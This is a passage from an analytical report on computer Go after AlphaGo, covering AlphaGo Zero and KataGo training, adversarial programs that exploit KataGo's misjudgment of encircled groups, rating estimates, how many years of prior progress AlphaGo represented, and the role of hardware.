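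The loss partly supports Baudiš's expectation of trouble in unusual fights. We can't tell from one game how common such positions were, but there may have been another two days later, in the fifth game. Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four, again in the middle of the board, while Hassabis suggested it might have been a creative new move. The game stayed close until the end, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

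## Go programs after AlphaGo, 2017–2026

In January 2017 a new version of AlphaGo, known as AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A program with less than a 94% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 2.5% of the time, so Master was probably at least 480 Elo points stronger than its typical opponent. Later that year AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. In October DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which was even stronger and had learned without any human games.

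### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Master and Zero each merged the earlier versions' policy and value networks into one network with two outputs. Master still learned from human games at first, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's playouts and hand-designed inputs. Only Zero used no human games, playouts or hand-designed inputs. Its input was the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the colour to move.

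In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues describe a training loop that begins with random play:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it searches 1,600 times down the tree, and the network evaluates the position at the end of each descent.
2. For each position, the program stores the share of the search that each move received, and later who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards those shares and its estimate of the winner moves towards the result.
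4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test only about 2% of the time.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π is a move's share of the search and p is the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the search divides its effort 60%, 30% and 10%. The middle term is then 0.99, and it would fall to 0.90 if the probabilities matched the shares. If v is 0.2 and the player wins, the first term adds 0.64.

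The search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training transfers some of this improvement to the network, which makes the next search better. AlphaGo Fan's policy network played without search in self-play, so it had no better moves from search to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted 54% of professional moves, against 49% for the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was stronger within a day. The new design used residual connections, which let a layer's input skip ahead and make deep networks easier to train. These added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

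A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. The table gives the published ratings, all from games at five seconds a move.

| Version | Elo rating | Hardware in play | Human games in training | Playouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs, many machines | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs, many machines | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs, one machine | Yes | Yes |
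| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 | 4 TPUs, one machine | No | No |

Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs. In a separate match with two hours per player, Zero beat Master 89 games to 11. That score implies a lead of 363 points, close to the 327-point lead in the table.

The rating gaps between AlphaGo versions are better established than the gaps between those versions and human players. Silver and colleagues kept the 2016 ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three older programs fixed, and included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They write that without the human matches, AlphaGo's games against itself would have made its ratings unrealistically high. But only earlier versions of AlphaGo link Master and Zero to human players on this scale.

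### Other teams catch up

Other programs reached professional level about a year after the Lee Sedol match. In March 2017 Zen, playing without a handicap, lost to Park Junghwan and Mi Yuting, two of the world's best players, but beat the Japanese champion Yuta Iyama. The same month Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat the Japanese professional Ryo Ichiriki, also without a handicap.

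DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but its papers described the method in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Leela Zero, an open project that ran on volunteers' computers, began in late 2017. In 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, whose developers included Yuandong Tian of Darkforest. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked between 3rd and 30th in the world. A second company therefore had a probably superhuman program about two years after AlphaGo beat Lee.

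Training ELF still required a large company's hardware, using 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then trained KataGo on about 27 GPUs in 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that KataGo won 60% to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF's final version.

### How KataGo saved computing power

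A program that trains by self-play gets only one result per game, a win or a loss, from which to learn how to judge hundreds of positions. Most of KataGo's changes let it get more information from each game or hour of computing.

**Mixed search sizes.** Short searches produce more games, which helps the network learn to judge positions, but long searches give better examples of good moves. KataGo ran a full search of 1,000 descents on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 200 on the rest. This averaged 400 descents per turn, so the same amount of computation produced 2.5 times as many games as full searches on every turn would have. KataGo learned moves only from the full searches, which left it with about 60% as many move examples as it would have had by searching fully on every turn.

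**Forced exploration.** Self-play adds random noise to the move probabilities so that the search tries unexpected moves. The search may not return to a good move that looks bad at first, so KataGo gave each move it had tried a minimum share of the search. Before training, it subtracted the wasted visits so that the network did not learn to play bad moves the search had been forced to examine.

Each convolutional filter covers only a small area of the board at a time. KataGo added layers that calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and pass them to every point. This helps with ko fights, where the best local move depends on threats elsewhere.

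KataGo also learned to predict the opponent's reply, the final score and the owner of each point. If it lost a game because it had misjudged one corner, the ownership prediction showed which corner.

The network received a few facts that AlphaGo Zero had to learn, such as the number of liberties and whether a ladder works.

Wu removed the changes one at a time in two-day training runs and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength.

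| Change removed | Training time |
|---|---|
| Forced exploration and the subtraction afterwards | × 1.25 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | × 1.30 |
| Mixed search sizes | × 1.37 |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | × 1.55 |
| Whole-board summaries | × 1.60 |
| Predicting ownership and score | × 1.65 |

These factors multiply to about 9. In total, training took about 50 times less computing than ELF and 10 times less than Leela Zero, though the Leela Zero figure relies on rough estimates. Wu thinks the short tests understate the gains, because several changes helped more as training went on, and attributes some of the rest of the saving to differences in engineering. The saving also suggests that some of DeepMind's computing made up for unrefined methods.

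KataGo's training later moved to volunteers' computers. By 2022 it had used at least 15,881 GPU-days (43 GPU-years), still less than ELF had used.

### Strength at different search sizes

KataGo users can set the number of visits, or descents through the search tree, that the program makes for each move. Papers on these programs often call visits playouts, although KataGo does not play the game to the end. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of the best network of 2022 at each setting on the goratings.org scale, where the top human then had 3,845 points.

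| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Top 500 in the world |
| More than 128 | Above 3,845 | Superhuman |
| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the best human |

The ratings come from a chain of comparisons. Wang and colleagues first assumed that ELF, with 80,000 visits a move, would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which puts its rating at about 4,245. They added 150 points for ELF's later network and treated the 2019 KataGo as equal to it. They then subtracted 834 points for cutting the search to 1,600 visits. The last step was to subtract another 823 points, because the 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the 1,600-visit version.

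ELF's 20 straight wins against four professionals show only that its true win rate against them was probably at least 83%. If its true lead over the best human was 200 points smaller than assumed, every rating in the table is 200 points too high, though KataGo with 512 visits would still be far ahead of any person. The estimate for KataGo without search has some independent support, since similar networks ranked on KGS among players from Europe's top 100.

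### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues also trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer rules KataGo used, stones that remain on the board count as alive, even if a human player would regard them as dead. KataGo passed while such stones were still inside its territory, so it lost the points there. Banning early passes stopped this trick completely.

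The second adversary won by capturing stones. It built a small living group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the whole ring.

This adversary's win rate fell only slowly as KataGo searched more. It won every game when KataGo played without search, 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

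Yet amateurs could easily beat the adversary, which had learned one trick rather than how to play well. Its training had used 14% as much computing as KataGo's. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player and co-author of the paper, studied its games and used the method himself without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo account on KGS, including one in which he gave it nine handicap stones. People have since used the same trick against ELF, Leela Zero and Fine Art.

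### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its training games. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new adversaries against each.

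| Program attacked | KataGo-style visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the second row exploits the rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. All the other attacks in the table use rings.

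In the nine-round repair, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training the program to resist it. The final program beat the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The new adversary rarely won at 4,096 visits, so the repair made the program harder to beat.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge whether a group is alive from local clues, which fail on a large ring. The transformer provided a test of this explanation because it can compare distant points directly, but it made the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself seldom encounters positions that neither side has learned to exploit, so it may never learn to judge them. They did not test this, and a much larger transformer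 might do better.

### Elo ratings and general strength

An Elo rating predicts results only against opponents like those a program has already played. The ring adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits implies a lead of about 620 points over a version of KataGo rated above 4,500. Based on those games alone, the adversary's rating would be above 5,100, higher than any human's in history, although ordinary amateurs beat it.

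Less extreme cases also cause problems. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, by comparing it with older programs of known rank. They got 3,174 points when they started from GNU Go, and 3,419 or 3,813 when they started from Pachi, depending on Pachi's search size. By these estimates, the same program could be anything from a good professional to nearly the best player in the world. The chains of comparisons span enormous gaps in strength, and small errors at the weak end grow along the way.

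AlphaGo's ratings are therefore reasonable evidence of how it would do against professionals and other programs that play normal Go, but little evidence of how bad its worst mistakes were. Nobody outside DeepMind could attack AlphaGo as Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. But Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat the copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits, so AlphaGo probably had similar weaknesses.

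### Human players since AlphaGo

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer some that professionals had not known. Plaat writes that players now study AlphaGo's games for new ideas, and many use KataGo to analyse their own. Ratings only compare people with one another, so it is hard to tell from them how much this has improved human play.

Games against programs give a more direct comparison, though the programs keep changing too. Public training of KataGo continued in 2025, and the project's May 2026 release notes list experimental support for training transformers.

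In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first badly but won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes the second game as the first official win by a professional over KataGo. Professionals had done very badly against it at this handicap before, and few expected Shin to win the match, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026).

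The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin did not need the ring trick. In the second game he chose a long corner sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights and protected his lead. The newspaper adds that people find such a program hard to fight because when it leaves a weak group undefended, they assume it has already found a way to save the group.

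The two-stone handicap gave Shin a lead of about 17 or 18 points, or roughly one and a quarter free moves. At KGS's 226 Elo points per rank, that would offset less than 300 Elo points, but Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo, with only 512 visits, was more than 600 Elo points stronger than the best human. A stone may be worth far more Elo points at this level, the estimate of KataGo's lead may be too high, or Shin may have been lucky. Two wins in three games are consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

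## How many years of earlier progress AlphaGo represented

AlphaGo Fan represented roughly five to eight years of earlier progress, if the earlier rate is calculated over a long stretch of the record and both the rate and AlphaGo Fan's jump are measured in stones. Other choices give estimates from two years to more than fifty.

In *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, converts a jump into years of earlier progress by dividing its size by the average yearly progress before it. In the group's example, a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago has been improving by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of prior progress. Five of those years have already passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The group calls this a discontinuity of 95 years,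 and it classes discontinuities as moderate from 10 years and large from 100.

AI Impacts wanted to measure progress in Go, but Go is not among the 21 completed case studies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes the group's list of research ideas, which describes recent Go programs as a particularly important case. Chess is among the completed studies, and it showed no discontinuity of more than ten years of earlier progress between 1984 and 2018.

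The number of years of earlier progress AlphaGo represented depends on the earlier program chosen as the starting point, the version of AlphaGo compared with it, the unit used to measure progress, and the years used to calculate the earlier rate of progress.

### The jump in stones

In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, the strongest other program, was 961 points on one machine and 1,211 points in the distributed version. At 230 points a stone, the jump was

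961 / 230 = 4.2 stones on one machine

1,211 / 230 = 5.3 stones distributed

At one stone a year, these jumps are worth about four and five years.

The handicap games are a check that depends much less on the 230-point conversion. They suggest that AlphaGo on one machine was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone and 4.4 stones stronger than Zen. The 95% intervals that Silver and colleagues give for its win rates correspond to leads of 3.6 to 4.3 stones over Crazy Stone and 3.9 to 4.8 over Zen. The ratings imply leads of 4.2 and 4.4 stones, which are within those ranges.

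The distributed version played no handicap games, but its results against the single-machine version add 0.9 stones, which puts it about 4.8 stones above Crazy Stone. This is half a stone less than the ratings imply. Even the 4.8-stone estimate may be slightly high, because Monte Carlo programs tend to give away points when they are ahead and so may waste part of a handicap.

The jump looks smaller when measured by games against people. Under Wedd's conversion rules, Fan Hui's professional 2 dan equals an amateur 6⅔ dan. AlphaGo Fan's 232-point lead over him adds one rank, for a total of about 7.7 dan. Earlier programs had beaten 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap, which corresponds to 5½ dan. AlphaGo Fan was therefore only about two ranks above the hardest test they had passed, though with only ten games the gap could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.4 ranks. The same method puts AlphaGo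 Lee at about 10 dan, 4½ ranks above the earlier programs, whereas by its rating it was nearly eight stones stronger than Crazy Stone.

Part of this disagreement probably comes from Wedd's rules, which fit all nine professional grades into less than three ranks and treat Lee Sedol as an ordinary 9p. The tournament may also have understated the older programs' strength, because they had only five seconds a move and, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, the versions on sale may differ from those with the best KGS ranks. The handicap games are better evidence of the gap between programs, but the human matches cast doubt on estimates much above five stones for AlphaGo Fan.

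### The prior rate

Grace's figure of one stone a year covers about three decades, but its earliest part is based on informed guesses. The public matches give a rate without those guesses. In 1991 Goliath beat three 5 dans with a 17-stone handicap, a test of −11½ on Wedd's scale, or between 12 and 13 kyu. In March 2012 Zen passed the 5½-dan test. That is a rise of 17 ranks in 21 years, or 0.81 a year. No program passed a harder test before AlphaGo, so extending the period to 2015 lowers the rate to 0.71.

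Measuring from a later start changes the rate little, as long as the period includes both fast and slow years. Between Crazy Stone's win at seven stones in December 2008 and the end of 2015, the hardest test that programs had passed rose by about two-thirds of a rank a year. This period covers only programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, so its rate is a useful check on the rate from the earlier start, which mixes several generations of programs.

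Thompson and colleagues give a rate of 84 European rating points a year, which is 0.84 of a rank, or about 193 points on DeepMind's scale. Dividing the rating gaps by 193 gives five years of progress for AlphaGo on one machine and six for the distributed version. Dividing them by 84 gives 11 and 14 years, but this mixes the two scales.

Their average also includes AlphaGo's successors, so it is not a true measure of the rate of progress before AlphaGo. A big enough jump raises the average and therefore appears to equal fewer years of progress. The effect could be substantial here, because their rating of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero is about 2,500 points above a European 6 dan, which is about the gap between a 6 dan and a 20 kyu.

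Converting the whole climb from 1991 to 2012 into Elo points gives a long estimate without mixing scales. Under the European commission's 2020 formula, the climb is about 1,340 points, or 64 a year, and distributed AlphaGo's lead would equal 19 years of progress. With the wider ranks used on KGS, the climb is about 3,000 points, or 144 a year, and the lead equals eight years. Most of the climb was at kyu level, where each rank is worth fewer Elo points, so assuming steady progress in Elo makes AlphaGo look more exceptional than assuming steady progress in stones.

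The record is too uneven to show which line fits better. Stones are still the safer unit because the early evidence consists of handicap games, which need no conversion to Elo, and because DeepMind's own handicap games confirm the size of the jump in stones.

### How much each choice matters

The next table gives years of prior progress, without subtracting any time that had passed. Darkforest and Crazy Stone share a row because Darkforest was ranked 5 dan on KGS, and yoyoma guessed the same rank for the versions of Crazy Stone and Zen in DeepMind's tournament. If that guess is right, Zen19X was about two stones stronger than the tournament version of Zen.

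| AlphaGo version | Starting program | Jump in stones | 1.8 stones a year (2009–2012) | 1 stone a year (Grace) | 0.71 stones a year (1991–2015) | 1 stone in 3¾ years (2012–2015) | 84 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, one machine | Crazy Stone | 4.2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Fan, distributed | Crazy Stone or Darkforest | 5.3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 14 |
| Fan, distributed | Zen19X | 3.4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
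| Lee | Crazy Stone | 7.9 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 30 | 22 |
| Lee | Zen19X | 6.0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 16 |

The estimate depends most on which years are used for the prior rate. Within each row, the estimate from the slow years is almost seven times the one from the fast years. The slow-year figures are also minimums, because Zen gained at most one stone in those 3¾ years. Zen's rank in slower games rose by about 0.1 a year, and at that rate distributed AlphaGo would represent 53 years of earlier progress. The number of years grows without limit as the prior rate approaches zero, so at very low rates it reflects small errors in the rate more than the size of the jump.

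The slow years are a defensible baseline because they came immediately before AlphaGo, and programmers who had watched them expected slow progress to continue. But they make up less than four years of a very uneven record, and using the flattest stretch before a jump makes the jump look like many years of progress. The fast years bias the estimate the other way, because 1.8 stones a year was the rate during the best part of the climb and no longer applied in 2012.

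The estimate can nearly double depending on which version of AlphaGo is used as the end point. The distributed version is the right one for October 2015, because it beat Fan Hui. The single-machine version allows a fairer comparison with the other programs, though it still had much more hardware. AlphaGo Lee is a reasonable end point for the project as a whole, but its rating includes another five months of work, worth about 2.6 stones at 230 points per stone. Games between related versions probably inflate that rating, so the rows for AlphaGo Lee are less certain than the others.

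Measuring from Zen19X shortens the estimate by about two years, at one stone a year. Zen19X reached 7 dan more than three months after the Fan Hui match in October 2015, so it cannot be the starting point for that jump. It is a fairer starting point for AlphaGo Lee, because the public programs were visibly improving again by February 2016.

The best-supported comparison is therefore the gap in stones between distributed AlphaGo and Crazy Stone. At the earlier rate of progress, between two-thirds of a stone and one stone a year, that gap represents five to eight years.

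### Years ahead of the trend

To calculate how many years ahead of schedule an advance came, AI Impacts takes the years of prior progress it represents and subtracts the time since the previous data point. By this method, a field that makes no progress for a century and then catches up all at once has no discontinuity. In Go, the previous record dates from March 2012, about 3.6 years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

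At a rate of one stone a year, distributed AlphaGo represented 5.3 years of earlier progress and arrived only 1.7 years early. At 0.81 stones a year, the match record's rate of improvement up to 2012, it represented 6.5 years of progress and arrived 2.9 years early. AlphaGo Lee came four years after the 2012 record. If AlphaGo Fan is not counted as a data point in between, AlphaGo Lee was four to six years ahead of the trend. All these figures are well below the group's ten-year threshold.

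Using the programs of 2015 as the previous data point would raise the figure for AlphaGo Fan to about seven years, because less than a year had passed since then and the prior rate of progress would be lower. That is still below the ten-year threshold. The discontinuity exceeds ten years only at the slow rate of 2012 to 2015 or with a straight-line trend in Elo, and the straight-line estimate is also below ten years if KGS's wider ranks are used.

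For comparison, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* shows a jump in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress on a Swedish list of chess program ratings. Grace dates a jump on the same list to about the end of 2008, when the testers moved to faster computers and a new version of Rybka took the lead. If these are the same jump, part of the five years came from the faster computers. AlphaGo's figures also include the effect of its hardware.

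### The change of 2006 by the same method

Monte Carlo tree search also ended a standstill. GNU Go's best KGS rank was 5 kyu, and MoGo reached 2 kyu, three stones higher, in 2007. By the end of 2008 the best programs were at about 1 kyu or 1 dan, four or five stones above GNU Go.

From Goliath's 1991 result to GNU Go's rank in 2005, programs gained 7½ ranks in 14 years, or 0.54 a year. At that rate, MoGo's gain equaled five to six years of earlier progress, and the total gain by the end of 2008 equaled seven to nine years. AlphaGo Fan's gain equaled about seven years of progress at the comparable rate for 1991 to 2015. Both gains look much larger when compared with only the slow years that preceded them. From HandTalk's wins in 1997 to 2005, programs gained only about half a rank, and at that rate MoGo's three-stone gain would have taken 48 years.

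The two changes are thus similar in size when measured in stones, but the gain from Monte Carlo tree search took longer. Programs using it improved in public over about two years, whereas AlphaGo's whole advantage over other programs became visible at once. DeepMind must have had weaker versions during development, since the network that Maddison and colleagues published in December 2014 played at only about 1 or 2 kyu without search. If those versions had played on KGS, the record would show a very steep climb over less than a year instead of a single jump.

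AlphaGo's jump in Elo points was clearly bigger than MoGo's. MoGo's three stones were worth about 220 points by the European commission's formula and about 450 by KGS's, compared with 961 or 1,211 for AlphaGo.

AI Impacts' subtraction makes the change of 2006 look even smaller. MoGo was three to four years early if the previous data point is GNU Go in 2005, but late if it is HandTalk in 1997. Programs had gained more than a rank a year from 1991 to 1997, and at that rate they would have reached about 7 dan by 2007. Monte Carlo tree search made up only part of the shortfall from that trend since HandTalk, while AlphaGo exceeded the trend.

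### From beginner to superhuman

A jump of five stones is a small part of the progress that Go programs had made. Grace estimates that they took up to 19 years from the first program in 1968 to reach human beginner level, and then more than 30 years to become superhuman.

Two results support 2017 as the end date. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0, though three games are too few to prove that it was stronger. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. If that older version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half of its games against him. This assumes that odds multiply from one pairing to the next, which is doubtful for related programs, but the 11% requirement is so low that the conclusion is fairly safe. One could also argue for 2016, since AlphaGo Lee beat one of the world's best players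 that March.

The start date is much less certain. Grace gives 1987 only as the latest plausible year, and Bruce Wilcox's program was already better than an absolute beginner in the late 1970s. Crossing the human range may therefore have taken nearly 40 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess, where programs were at beginner level almost from the start.

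Wedd's scale has 38 ranks between a 30-kyu beginner and a 9-dan professional. The programs of 2015 were about 3½ ranks below a 9-dan professional. They would have reached that level around 2019 if they had improved by one stone a year, around 2020 or 2021 at 0.71 stones a year, and around 2029 at the slow rate of 2012 to 2015. Zen19X's improvement in January 2016 makes 2029 look too late.

According to *Update on Computers Playing Go*, Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, told Bloomberg after the Fan Hui match that programs were five to ten years ahead of where he had expected. His estimate is higher than the two or three years by which AlphaGo beat the trend up to 2012, but it is reasonable for someone who had watched programs barely improve after 2012.

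## How much of the jump was computing power

AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than its rivals, and its jump in strength, estimated at five to eight years of earlier progress, includes whatever strength that hardware added. DeepMind used computing power to train the policy and value networks, and AlphaGo used it during games to examine more positions before each move. Running on many machines instead of one accounted for only about a fifth of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The single-machine version, which ran the networks on GPUs, accounted for the rest. The effects of hardware and methods on that version's strength are hard to separate because the older programs would not have benefited from GPUs.

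### AlphaGo on different hardware

In DeepMind's tournament, single-machine AlphaGo ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs, and Zen on 8 CPUs. The commercial version of Zen probably imposed the limit of 8, since Zen's developers were running their own version on 64 cores in October 2015.

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on different hardware, allowing two seconds per move. A search thread is one of the streams of descents and playouts that run at the same time.

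| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 8 | 48 | 8 | 2,665 |
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The version that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many GPUs as the single-machine version and 25 times as many CPUs, and it won 77% of the games between them. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of

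400 × log₁₀(0.77 / 0.23) = 210 points

The number of GPUs rose 22-fold, and log₁₀(22) is 1.34, so each tenfold increase added about 155 points, or 47 per doubling. The 95% interval for the win rate, 70% to 82%, corresponds to 110 to 195 points per tenfold increase. The lead in the published ratings is 250 points because those ratings also reflect games against other versions.

Going from two GPUs to one lowered AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, far more than the 152 points lost in going from eight to two. The single GPU was probably a bottleneck. The policy network took 4.8 milliseconds per position, so one GPU could process about 400 positions in two seconds, split between two networks. In the same time, 40 threads could run up to 80,000 playouts. AlphaGo averaged the value network's results separately from the playouts and gave each average half the weight, even if the value network had evaluated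 very few positions. With one GPU, half of each estimate was therefore based on little evidence. A version tuned for a single GPU would probably have done better.

Distributed AlphaGo was rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. How much of that lead came from hardware depends heavily on what counts as an ordinary machine.

| Machine taken as ordinary | AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone on it | Share of the 1,211 points from further hardware |
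|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 252 | 79% |
| 48 CPUs, 2 GPUs | 809 | 33% |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 961 | 21% |

These leads are approximate because AlphaGo had two seconds a move in the hardware test, while Crazy Stone had five in the tournament. However, the 8-GPU version of AlphaGo has the same rating in both. The second row seems the fairest comparison, since it avoids the bottleneck and a small team could afford two GPUs; Tian and Zhu trained Darkforest on a machine with four. By that measure, two-thirds of the lead did not depend on unusual hardware during play.

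Darkforest also shows that GPUs achieved little without the right methods. It ran on 44 GPUs, more than five times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, but was still about four ranks weaker, judging by its KGS rank. When DeepMind switched off both of AlphaGo's networks, the program was weaker than Crazy Stone despite having more CPUs.

### What a doubling was worth to other programs

Programmers had already measured how Monte Carlo programs improved with computing power, usually by changing the number of playouts per move. Grace reprints two of these tests. In the first, from *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly gave the free program Pachi more and more playouts and rated it against another program. The second, from 2008, compared MoGo with a weaker program, FatMan. To start at about equal strength, MoGo got 64 playouts a move and FatMan 1,024, so MoGo's better methods made up for having one-sixteenth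 as many playouts. Each further doubling of playouts added roughly 100 Elo points, and the gains shrank as the playouts increased. Pachi gained less when it ran on clusters of computers that did not share memory.

Programs with neural networks seem to gain more from extra thinking time. In *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, Laskos played a later version of Crazy Stone, which had a neural network, against itself, giving one side ten seconds a move and the other five. The side with ten seconds won 58 of 80 games on a phone and 56 of 80 on a PC. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports that doubling the search added about 200 Elo points even for the fully trained program.

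| Program | What doubled | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Pachi, MoGo and FatMan | Playouts | About 100, shrinking |
| AlphaGo, from 1 to 32 threads | Search threads | 190 at first, 89 at the end |
| AlphaGo, from 8 to 176 GPUs | Machines | 47 |
| Crazy Stone with a neural network | Time per move | 168 on a phone, 147 on a PC |
| ELF OpenGo | Size of the search | About 200 |

The two Crazy Stone results have margins of error of roughly 80 to 100 points either way, so they do not rule out a gain of 100. Games between near-copies of a program also tend to exaggerate differences. Even so, AlphaGo gained remarkably little from adding machines, probably because of the usual losses in parallel search, which do not occur when a program is given more time instead.

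### Matching AlphaGo with playouts alone

If each doubling of hardware added a steady 100 points, Crazy Stone would have needed 9.6 doublings to close its 961-point gap with single-machine AlphaGo. That is about 780 times the hardware, or some 25,000 CPUs instead of 32. If processors had kept doubling in speed every two years, an ordinary machine would have caught up in about 19 years. Matching the distributed version would have taken 12.1 doublings, or 4,400 times the hardware.

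The assumption of a steady gain matters enormously over that many doublings. Suppose instead that each doubling adds 10% less than the one before. The total gain after n doublings is then

100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This total reaches 961 only after 31 doublings, or about two billion times the hardware, and it never reaches 1,211. The 10% is invented. Gains did shrink in tests of Pachi and MoGo, but nobody had measured how fast they shrink over so wide a range.

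The tests are also limited evidence about the full board. In *Go questions*, a discussion among game programmers, Coulom points out that the study of MoGo and FatMan used the 9×9 board. He guessed, from very little data, that the returns from more computing power diminish even faster in games against people. After Crazy Stone lost to Dickhut in 2014, Coulom said it would have misplayed one of the fights even with 1,000 times the computing power, which is more than the 780-fold estimate. The estimate is best read as a minimum.

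For small differences in hardware, the estimate of 100 points per doubling is more reliable. Single-machine AlphaGo had one and a half times as many CPUs as Crazy Stone, worth about 60 points, and six times as many as Zen, worth about 260. With equal CPUs, it would have led Crazy Stone by around 900 points and Zen by around 740.

### The correlation across Go programs

Another way to estimate the effect of hardware is to compare many programs that ran on different machines. Thompson and colleagues collected games between programs and people, many of them from Wedd's list, and asked developers and players to fill in missing details. They had 104 data points with known computing power, all from 1990 or later. The straight line that fits them best is

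rating = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(billions of operations per second)

A tenfold increase in computing power goes with a Go rating 246 points higher, or 74 points per doubling. The slope for chess is almost the same, at 242, but chess programs lie much closer to their trend line. Computing power explains 88% of the variance in chess ratings and 49% in Go. A typical Go program is about 400 points, or several ranks, off the trend line.

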